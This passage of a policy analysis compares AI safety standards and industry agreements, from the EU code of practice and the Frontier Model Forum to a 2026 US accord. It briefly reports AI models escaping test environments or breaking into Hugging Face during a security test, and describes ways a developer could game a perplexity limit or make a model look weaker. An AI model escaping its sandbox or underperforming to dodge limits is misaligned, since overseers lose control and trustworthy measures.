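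The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk". A developer of such a model must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release. It must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It generally has to use independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or it can't find anyone suitable.

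The safety chapter scores about 8. It gets full marks for specific acts, triggers and consequences, the last because the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. It gets one point for cost, because several signatories were already doing much of what it requires, and one for outside checking, because developers choose their own evaluators.

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

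Meta and xAI are frontier developers, yet both were more reluctant than IBM, so exposure to frontier risk doesn't explain these choices well. The two companies' objections fit their business models and compliance costs better. Meta had released the weights of its leading models, and xAI accepted the rules on catastrophic risk but not those on copyright and transparency.

The code's structure probably made it easier for varied companies to sign. A small developer can accept the whole code with little burden because the safety chapter doesn't apply to its models. Gilligan's theory of treaties supports this kind of tiered arrangement.

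Companies also had less power over the text than they would in an association. They could lobby the drafters, but a company that disliked the result could only refuse to sign, and even then the Act would still apply to it. In a report covered in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*, two campaign groups accused large technology companies, particularly American ones, of lobbying intensely to weaken the code.

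The drafters published three drafts before the final version, so researchers can check whether the rules were weakened along the way. In the third draft, for example, they moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model had to assess to a list of risks to consider. Assessing catastrophic risks, including weapons and loss of control, stayed compulsory. The change is consistent with successful lobbying, but some experts also doubted that discrimination belonged in a chapter about systemic risk.

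### Legal backing and authorship

The EU code had both independent drafters and legal backing, so either could explain its high score. British and South Korean officials organised the Seoul commitments and American officials secured the White House ones, yet neither text has penalties. Company experts wrote much of EN 18286, which the Act backs and which scores 7. This limited evidence suggests that legal backing matters more than who writes the text.

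Part of this result is due to the scale, which automatically adds two points when a law allows fines. Without the points for consequences, the EU code and the Seoul promise to publish both score 6, EN 18286 scores 5, and the other two standing texts and the White House commitments score 4. The scale also misses much of the difference between the EU code and the Seoul promise, because a developer could satisfy the Seoul promise with one document, while the EU code requires a separate report for each covered model.

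Frontier developers may also prefer weak arrangements for themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six forms of AI governance and considers the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories the weakest in design. One explanation it offers is that the laboratories designed them to be voluntary.

Mistral's behaviour is perhaps the most useful evidence on legal backing, because the same company faced commitments with and without it. The French developer signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework by the deadline, when there was no penalty for missing it. Six months later it signed the EU code, which is backed by a law and requires a framework for any model with systemic risk. But this is one company, it was much closer to European regulators than its American rivals were, and signing doesn't prove that it complied.

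## What frontier developers have codified among themselves

The Frontier Model Forum has six members and admits only companies that develop or deploy models at or near the frontier. Since 2023 it has helped pay for useful safety tests and set up a channel through which members warn one another about attacks. But its published texts require little of existing members, and most of these texts score lower for stringency than those of the mixed coalitions. If varied membership were what weakens AI safety standards, the Forum's standards should have been the strictest.

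### Entry rules and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition would have admitted a company only when it was about to surpass every existing model. The Forum later adopted its looser definition, with the 12-month allowance, so that more companies could contribute.

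Few developers have joined the Forum. In June 2026, its executive director listed the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI and Mistral were not among them, though both train large models.

An applicant to the Frontier Model Forum must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for dealing with them. It must show that it supports outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also promise at least three years of funding and take part in workshops. The Forum lists no later check that a member still meets these conditions.

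The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Split equally among the six members, the 2025 figure would be $500,000 each. At least four of the six people on the Forum's board worked in policy or public affairs. At the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, by contrast, chief executives had to explain their plants' bad grades in person.

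A lack of money alone doesn't explain why the Forum has no inspectors. An INPO inspection takes roughly two person-years, so inspecting each of six AI developers every two years would take about six person-years annually. Paying for that might use up the Forum's current revenue, but its members could easily afford more.

### What the Forum supplies

The Forum's largest contribution to research is the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that began in late 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test even if they have no connection with the Forum.

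This is close to what Olson predicted for goods that one or a few members can supply to everyone. The four founding companies paid for the fund with help from philanthropists, including the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Amazon and Meta are not listed as supporters, although they can use the tests too. Their absence isn't clear evidence of free riding, because the fund began before either company joined the Forum and both now pay the Forum's fees.

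Information about threats goes to a narrower group. In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information about weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and limited to members. Access to this information is therefore a private reward for membership, and Olson thought such rewards could hold a group together.

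According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. The update doesn't give the number of warnings or show how evenly members contributed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, observed that very few details of how the system works were public. The system may be valuable, but outsiders can't verify that independently.

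In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the rating combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Two companies can then compare their findings and fix the worst problems first. Anthropic, a highly exposed member, had published an early draft of its own severity scale that July, after working on it with partners in its cyber-defence programme. It had thus already done some of the work at its own expense, although the Forum credits experts from across its membership.

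Some of this work also protects members' businesses. One of the Forum's papers concerns adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Meserole told Congress that the copy gains the original's capabilities without its safeguards. That is a safety problem, but the copier is also a competitor that has avoided much of the cost of research. Members would have good reason to co-operate on this even if they cared only about profit.

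### What the Forum asks of its members

The Frontier Model Forum had issued 18 short briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, according to its *Publications*. They mainly describe what members do and recommend practices in general terms.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a self-described survey, reports growing agreement that developers' safety frameworks should cover three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in harmful ways. But it requires no member to cover all three and sets no common threshold for any of them. The Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) similarly lists the safeguards that members use or are studying, along with their known weaknesses.

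The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) goes a little further. It advises companies to write down the steps of a possible attack, state their assumptions about the attacker and update both as new information arrives. It also finds an "emerging consensus" that companies should take extra precautions when a model can either significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carry out an entire attack without human help.

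The agreement is looser than it sounds, because the report acknowledges that nobody has settled what "significantly" means. The thresholds it lists for individual members vary widely. Amazon's threshold covers a model that materially helps someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking find new, valuable vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. One of Meta's thresholds requires a model to break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish by itself. A model could cross Amazon's threshold long before it met this requirement.

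The table scores the Forum's main texts on the ten-point stringency scale.

| Text | Specific act | Trigger | Cost | Outside checking | Consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission criteria | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Report on cyber risks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Information-sharing agreement, as publicly described | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Jailbreak rating scale | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
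| Report on risks and thresholds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The admission criteria score highest because a company applies at a definite point in time and the Forum can reject it. But the applicant supplies the evidence, and its competitors make up the board that oversees the Forum. None of the other texts scores as high as the Partnership on AI's guidance (4) or ISO/IEC 42001 (5), both of which came from groups with a far wider membership.

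This counts against the hypothesis that narrow groups write stricter rules, though less heavily than one might conclude from the numbers. The Forum presents its reports as descriptions of good practice, so it may never have tried to write binding rules. A precise description can later become a rule. The US standards committee INCITS is now developing a standard for managing risks from frontier AI, and ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited government, academia and civil society, as well as industry, to take part. Meserole publicly backed the project. If this much more varied committee produces firmer requirements than those in the Forum's reports, the hypothesis will look weaker still.

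### When rivals don't match a safeguard

The members' own safety frameworks are more demanding than the Forum's texts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* could grade such frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, because the companies had made substantial commitments in them. Most of the Forum's texts contain little that could be graded this way.

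But each framework also takes into account what other companies do. Some let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor goes without them. Others count only the danger a model adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere. The table follows the Forum's account of the frameworks in June 2025, except for Anthropic's entry, which reflects its policy of July 2026.

| Company | How other companies' conduct affects its duties | Conditions |
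|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable system without comparable protection | Must confirm that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google | May make its adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones | No equivalent conditions listed |
| Anthropic | Recommends strict measures for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them alone | Promises to match rivals' safety, or to delay, in certain cases |
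| Microsoft | Counts the capability a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | No equivalent conditions listed |
| Meta | Counts only "net new" outcomes that existing tools can't achieve | No equivalent conditions listed |
| Amazon | Counts only material help beyond public research and existing tools | No equivalent conditions listed |

There is a sensible case for these clauses. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a certain toxin, a company prevents little harm by making its own model refuse. A company may also lose customers if it keeps a costly safeguard that its competitors don't have.

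Measuring a model's risk against what is already available can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each developer will release a model if it adds no more than 2 units of risk to what is already available, and five developers in turn release models that each add 1.5. Every release passes the test, but the total risk rises by 7.5. If they had all measured from a fixed starting point with the same limit of 2, the second release would have failed. One careless outside company can cause the same drift by releasing an open-weight model, because that changes the baseline for everyone who measures against existing tools.

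The Forum's members had not settled this question by June 2025. At that time, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon looked at added risk. The Forum's report described both approaches and called the choice an open question. It suggested a possible compromise in which developers would commit to safeguards as strict as the "current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information with one another to show that they were complying. Such a commitment could stop standards from weakening further, but it would not require competitors to match the strictest company.

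### How Anthropic separated its plans from its advice

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force from July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), presents the company's own plans alongside "more ambitious" recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The difference is largest for AI that can take over the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by leading states nor malicious employees, up to the chief executive, would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work, have AI search those logs for threats, and publish a risk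 report that at least one disinterested outsider will review. A company could keep all of these substantial promises and still be unable to make the argument Anthropic recommends.

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. The bargaining model implies something similar when strictness drives customers away.

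According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, Anthropic's previous policy had presented some of the industry-wide recommendations as commitments the company would keep alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word. The critics have a point, because a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome offers limited protection.

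The new policy also makes Anthropic stricter when its competitors are strict. If all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety and to delay its models until it does. It also promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

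Whether these clauses apply depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. The first requires "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company could prevent it from taking effect. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information it needs.

The Forum's common texts therefore require less than members' own policies do, and they are much weaker than what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. This fits Underdal's law, since Anthropic says it promotes its recommendations through industry groups, yet the Forum has not adopted them as common rules. But this doesn't prove that another member objected. Anthropic may not have proposed them to the Forum, or lawyers may have advised against it.

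### A limit based on predicting text

Frontier developers can also disagree when they all want a common limit. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company that reached a limit would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, and the limits would change over time. They suggested using perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss, as the measure, an idea that came from Pachocki.

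A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its loss on a piece is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would take effect when a model's perplexity fell below an agreed number.

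A loss threshold has some attractions as a trigger. Developers already calculate loss during training, and it tends to fall fairly smoothly, so a company could see the limit approaching. The threshold would also be a measured value that doesn't depend on words like "significantly".

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could stop the text-prediction stage of training just short of the limit and then improve the model through reinforcement learning. Kaplan feared that a limit on perplexity would push companies to do this. A company might also make its model look weaker than it was by leaving the kind of text used in the test out of its training data.

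These are strong objections to using perplexity alone. Developers could combine it with tests of what finished models can do, and treat a company as having reached the limit if it crossed either threshold. That would be harder to game, but the companies would have to negotiate two thresholds instead of one.

Any measure also favours some companies over others. A limit on perplexity would restrict the company that gains most from predicting text, while a limit on programming scores would restrict the one that gains most from reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that either OpenAI or Anthropic chose its position for commercial reasons. But the same rule could still burden two companies very differently even if both have high exposure and closed models, so a forum made up only of frontier developers would still be heterogeneous.

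### Keeping out newcomers

Strict rules from a small group of leading companies may reflect self-interest instead of caution. A rule that burdens every company can still benefit a large one if it hurts smaller competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Suppose outside testing costs $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 25% for a start-up with $40 million, which may close as a result. If the start-up's former customers then bring the large developer $15 million a year in profit, the large developer gains a net $5 million a year, even if the testing prevents no accidents.

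Rules can exempt small companies, as California's statute does, and Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary work. But an exemption by size can miss dangerous models, since a small company might train or copy one cheaply. It may be better to base the rule on what a model can do and help small developers pay for the tests. The AI Safety Fund already provides some tests to outsiders, and Felstead suggests that laboratories could share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller ones.

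The Forum's rules give the objection some support, because the most demanding text is the one that applicants must satisfy. For now, exclusion does limited damage, since a developer doesn't need the Forum's permission to sell a model. But an excluded developer misses the warnings that members exchange, which could leave it and its users less safe. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Exclusion would matter much more under the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI if customers or officials came to treat its approval as a condition of doing business.

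### What competition law allows

Competition law may be another reason the Forum's texts are weak. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the strictest safety rules can resemble cartel agreements. Felstead identifies four concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information.

Antitrust law discourages binding rules more than shared research. The clearest example is a joint pause, in which developers all agree to stop work when a model fails a safety test. Whatever their reasons, they are agreeing to hold back a product. Developers who tell one another their release dates so that an assessor can plan its tests are sharing information that would also help them avoid competing. By contrast, a company that pays for a virology test and gives it away doesn't restrict anyone. Olson's theory predicts the same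 pattern, so it is hard to tell from the Forum's record which explanation matters more.

But the law doesn't explain everything the Forum has left out. Members could require one another to publish test results or hire independent assessors, which should raise fewer legal concerns than agreeing to delay releases. The chemical distributors' compulsory audits are a precedent. The law also doesn't stop a company from acting alone. Anthropic can keep its promise to match its competitors' safety without any agreement with them. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise.

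Felstead argues that doubt about the law can deter even legal co-operation. Until 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines which recognised that competitors sometimes need to work together. Felstead proposes new guidance from regulators, or legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. The Forum's members would obviously benefit from such protection, and a badly written exemption could protect an ordinary cartel. A narrow exemption might cover safety tests and threat reports but exclude prices and customers.

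In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety co-operation the antitrust laws allowed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information. In June 2026, Meserole was still telling Congress that the industry needed clear guidance.

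## The 2026 dispute over a US frontier AI standards body

In 2026 the largest American AI companies argued over whether a body like FINRA should examine frontier models before their release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted one. Meta objected, and Nvidia reportedly did too, though the evidence for this is weaker. By early December the three supporters were still planning their own body, and all five companies and Elon Musk's xAI had signed a looser accord with President Trump. The dispute is the closest thing to a direct test of the hypothesis, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in both a narrow group and a mixed one within a few weeks.

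### The Hassabis proposal

The Trump administration had already retreated once from reviewing new models. In May, Trump called off a planned executive order on AI. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributed the decision to a group of technology billionaires, while later reports attributed it to one phone call from David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. In June, Trump signed a milder order that asked developers to give the government early access to frontier models. An earlier draft had included a much longer review, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

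On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA. He wanted it running before the end of the year. Developers would at first submit new models for review voluntarily, but Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) noted that review could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

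Reports differ on how much notice developers would give before launching a model. Semafor reported 30 days, while Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported "up to 30 days", which a company could satisfy by handing over its model the day before release.

Several rivals praised the idea, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that would have the power to block releases from the agency's first day. Altman argued for an American-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. So even three highly exposed companies with similar products disagreed about how strong the regulator should be.

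### The draft order and the objections to it

The administration then circulated a draft executive order creating a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models. *The Information* learned of the order from two people who had seen a draft, and reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that it had stalled.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the plan with Trump by telephone in the week of August 17. Accounts of the call conflict:

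| Account | Who called | What Zuckerberg said |
|---|---|---|
| The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) | Trump | He raised objections but did not ask Trump to scrap the plan, and wanted appointees who shared Trump's light touch |
| Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* | Zuckerberg | He raised concerns |
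| Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* | Not stated | He advised Trump against the idea |

The first two accounts seem to come from the same pair of reporters, Sophia Cai and Charles Rollet, whose story ran in both *Politico* and *Business Insider*, so the disagreement about who called whom may have arisen when other outlets retold it. In the most detailed version, which came from a senior White House official, Zuckerberg stopped short of asking for cancellation. This is compatible with the other versions, since a person can advise against a plan without demanding its withdrawal. Even if the order had gone ahead, a regulator whose leaders all favoured light regulation might have been weak.

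Zuckerberg had given his reasons in an essay that month, writing that delaying a release by even a month would endanger the American lead over China, according to a summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks (*Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg privately told Trump he opposes the White House’s*, 2026).

Sacks promoted an alternative based on the Motion Picture Association, whose film ratings are voluntary. He complained that developers would have to queue for approval under the FINRA model, and he said that Musk preferred the ratings model. This is weak evidence that Musk lobbied for it, because the claim comes from Sacks, who was campaigning for that model himself. Musk also endorsed Amodei's call on September 12 for slower AI development, which suggests that he did not oppose all restraint.

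Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more openly hostile. According to The Straits Times, on September 14 he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and said they had no scientific basis.

Accounts also differ on why the order stalled. 李 (2026), in the Chinese financial news article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blamed public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Stan blamed a lack of support inside the administration. Both were summarising the same reporting by *The Information*. Both explanations may be right, because officials could have lost interest after hearing from the two executives. Nobody has shown that either man's objection was decisive.

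Meta and Nvidia did not belong to the group that wanted the new body, so they could not veto its rules by withholding consent, as in the seven-firm model. If their lobbying mattered, it worked by discouraging the government from backing those rules. A reluctant company can apparently weaken a standard from outside the coalition that writes it, which the hypothesis doesn't cover.

### A standards body without the government

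After the order stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government took a larger role, according to 李. The three companies therefore went ahead alone partly because officials had told them to. The result would be a private body with no federal overseer, which is weaker than what any of their leaders had asked for in July.

By late September a working group was considering candidates to lead the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. In early December the Authority was still a plan and had issued no standards.

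The Authority would work on testing, incident reports and auditors, and would also spell out what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary promises. That could be valuable because earlier pledges left much to each signatory's judgement.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. A private body with its own testers could add capacity, but it could also duplicate the government's work.

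Membership was also unsettled. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations, then include them if their models became capable enough. The Authority itself would set the benchmarks for deciding which models qualify.

Critics have a reasonable complaint about this arrangement. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them. A company that stays outside avoids the early costs but may later have to follow standards its competitors designed, which is one way of raising rivals' costs. The founders could answer much of this objection by giving smaller developers and outside experts seats on the committees that set the benchmarks.

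### The accord of September 29

Soon after resisting one set of rules, Zuckerberg began drafting another. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Ashley Gold, 2026) first reported that the pledge came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat together at a state dinner for China's president in late September. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Huang gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape the text.

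On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Later documents name SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now its AI division.) Microsoft's Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Nadella had praised the stricter Hassabis plan in July, so a dislike of oversight doesn't obviously explain why Microsoft didn't sign.

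The accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduced most of its text. Under it, each company should:

1. Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
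2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

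Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police one another because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. His reasoning is plausible, but the accord gives the companies no way to do this. Each one hires its own auditor and reports to its own board, and none has to show its results to the others. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations at least let chief executives see one another's grades.

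The accord originally had no deadlines. In October, Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On December 3 it met the six companies and agreed on the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee.

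The deadlines require less than they seem to. Auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on December 31 and wait years for a report. The minimum standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones.

### How the accord compares with the Authority

| Subject | Planned Authority | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Support for third-party tests, and perhaps its own | Company monitors its own models, with no outside test required before release |
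| Incidents | Common reporting rules | Company fixes problems and informs its board |
| Auditors | The Authority certifies them | Company chooses its own, with no stated qualifications |
| Board oversight | Not among the reported plans | An independent committee |
| Models covered | The Authority sets the benchmarks | No stated threshold |
| Penalties | Undecided | None |

The plan looks stricter in the first three rows. Certification would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly but unqualified auditor, and common incident rules would let outsiders compare companies. The accord is stronger on board oversight, which matters because directors can overrule managers rushing to release a product.

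This comparison unfairly favors a plan, however, because its sponsors have not yet had to agree on thresholds, deadlines or penalties, the details that negotiators tend to weaken. The accord already exists, so it can be scored on the ten-point stringency scale.

| Version | Specific act | Trigger | Cost | Outside checking | Consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As signed on September 29 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
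| With the December deadlines | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The two points for the trigger in the second row are generous, since the dates apply to hiring the auditor, not to the audit. Even so, a score of 5 equals that of ISO/IEC 42001 and is one point higher than that of the 2023 White House commitments. It is also higher than the scores of the Frontier Model Forum's reports and agreements, though the Forum's admission criteria scored 6.

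### Did the mixed membership weaken the accord?

The accord fits Underdal's law quite well. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted reviews of models before release, under federal oversight, but the text they signed with a group that included Meta and Nvidia requires neither the reviews nor the oversight. Zuckerberg told reporters that the aim was "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Amodei, who had wanted a federal agency, also signed but called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

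How the group wrote its text also matters. One of the least willing companies wrote the first draft, and the others had only a few days to consider it. If Amodei had written it, the same signatories might have agreed to a stricter accord.

But the mixed group accepted outside auditors, which a simple version of the hypothesis would not predict. The bargaining model can explain this if audits cost the companies little. The accord lets each company choose its own auditor, which is a small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. It does not include release delays, and delaying a major release by a month could be a large expense.

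The audit also covers something new. In 2023, companies promised to let independent experts test their models, whereas the accord calls for an outsider to check whether a company's own controls work. Testing may show that a model can help design a weapon, but it won't show whether anyone was monitoring the logs when a user asked for that help. The accord therefore added a useful check despite its mixed membership.

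The narrow group's record also weakens the case for blaming Meta and Nvidia. The Authority's three founders and Microsoft were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum for almost a year before Meta joined, and in that time they wrote no common rule requiring outside audits. Antitrust worries may have held them back, and government backing for a standards body would have eased those worries. But the accord shows that six competitors could promise to hire auditors without waiting for a new law.

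### Exposure and its rivals

The companies' positions provide a rough test of whether exposure explains the split.

| Company | Main activity | Reported view of a FINRA-style body | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Trains leading models | Proposed it | Yes |
| OpenAI | Trains leading models | In favour | Yes |
| Anthropic | Trains leading models | In favour, though Amodei wanted a federal agency | Yes |
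| Microsoft | Sells software and AI services, and trains models | In favour | No |
| Meta | Sells advertising and trains advanced models | Opposed | Yes |
| xAI | Trains advanced models | Opposed, according to Sacks | Yes |
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Opposed | Yes |

Nvidia, the least exposed of the seven, fits the hypothesis best, but even it had some exposure to other developers' carelessness. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, for nearly $13 billion. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face during a security test.

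Meta and xAI are harder to explain. Both train advanced models and sell products that use them, so a serious accident could badly hurt them. Meta had disclosed that one of its own models went beyond its test environment. Meta's advertising income might protect it if people lost trust in its AI, but Google also has advertising income, and it proposed the regulator.

Meta's business model better explains its position. A month's delay does little harm to a developer if its main competitors must wait too. If two American developers finish similar models on the same day and both wait 30 days, neither gains on the other. But if one of them competes mainly with a Chinese developer whose open-weight model is ready that day, the Chinese model has a month without competition. Meta has built much of its following with open-weight models, and its strongest competitors in that market are Chinese. Zuckerberg's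 argument about China may therefore have reflected a real commercial problem as well as a national one.

How close a company is to the lead may also explain whether it backed the plan. The three companies behind the Authority also made the strongest public models of late 2026. They can design tests around their existing practices, and customers may treat a certificate as proof of quality. Companies trying to catch up have more reason to fear a rule written by the leaders. xAI fits this explanation if Sacks described Musk's view correctly. Musk's support for a slowdown fits too, because a developer that is behind gains if the leaders pause. Microsoft is a partial exception, since Nadella backed the plan even though the company's own models trail the leaders'. But Microsoft has a large financial stake in OpenAI, so it also benefits from OpenAI's lead.

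These explanations are hard to separate with only seven companies. The three leaders all keep their best models closed, so a rule that suits leaders also tends to suit closed developers. A company that led the field while releasing its weights would help distinguish the two explanations. For now, exposure explains Nvidia's position, but explaining Meta's and xAI's requires either business model or closeness to the lead.

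### Security incidents and state laws

Membership also can't easily explain why the accord appeared when it did. In August, Zuckerberg was objecting to a regulator, but by the end of September he had written a pledge that included outside audits. Meta was still the same kind of business, but the pressure on it had grown.

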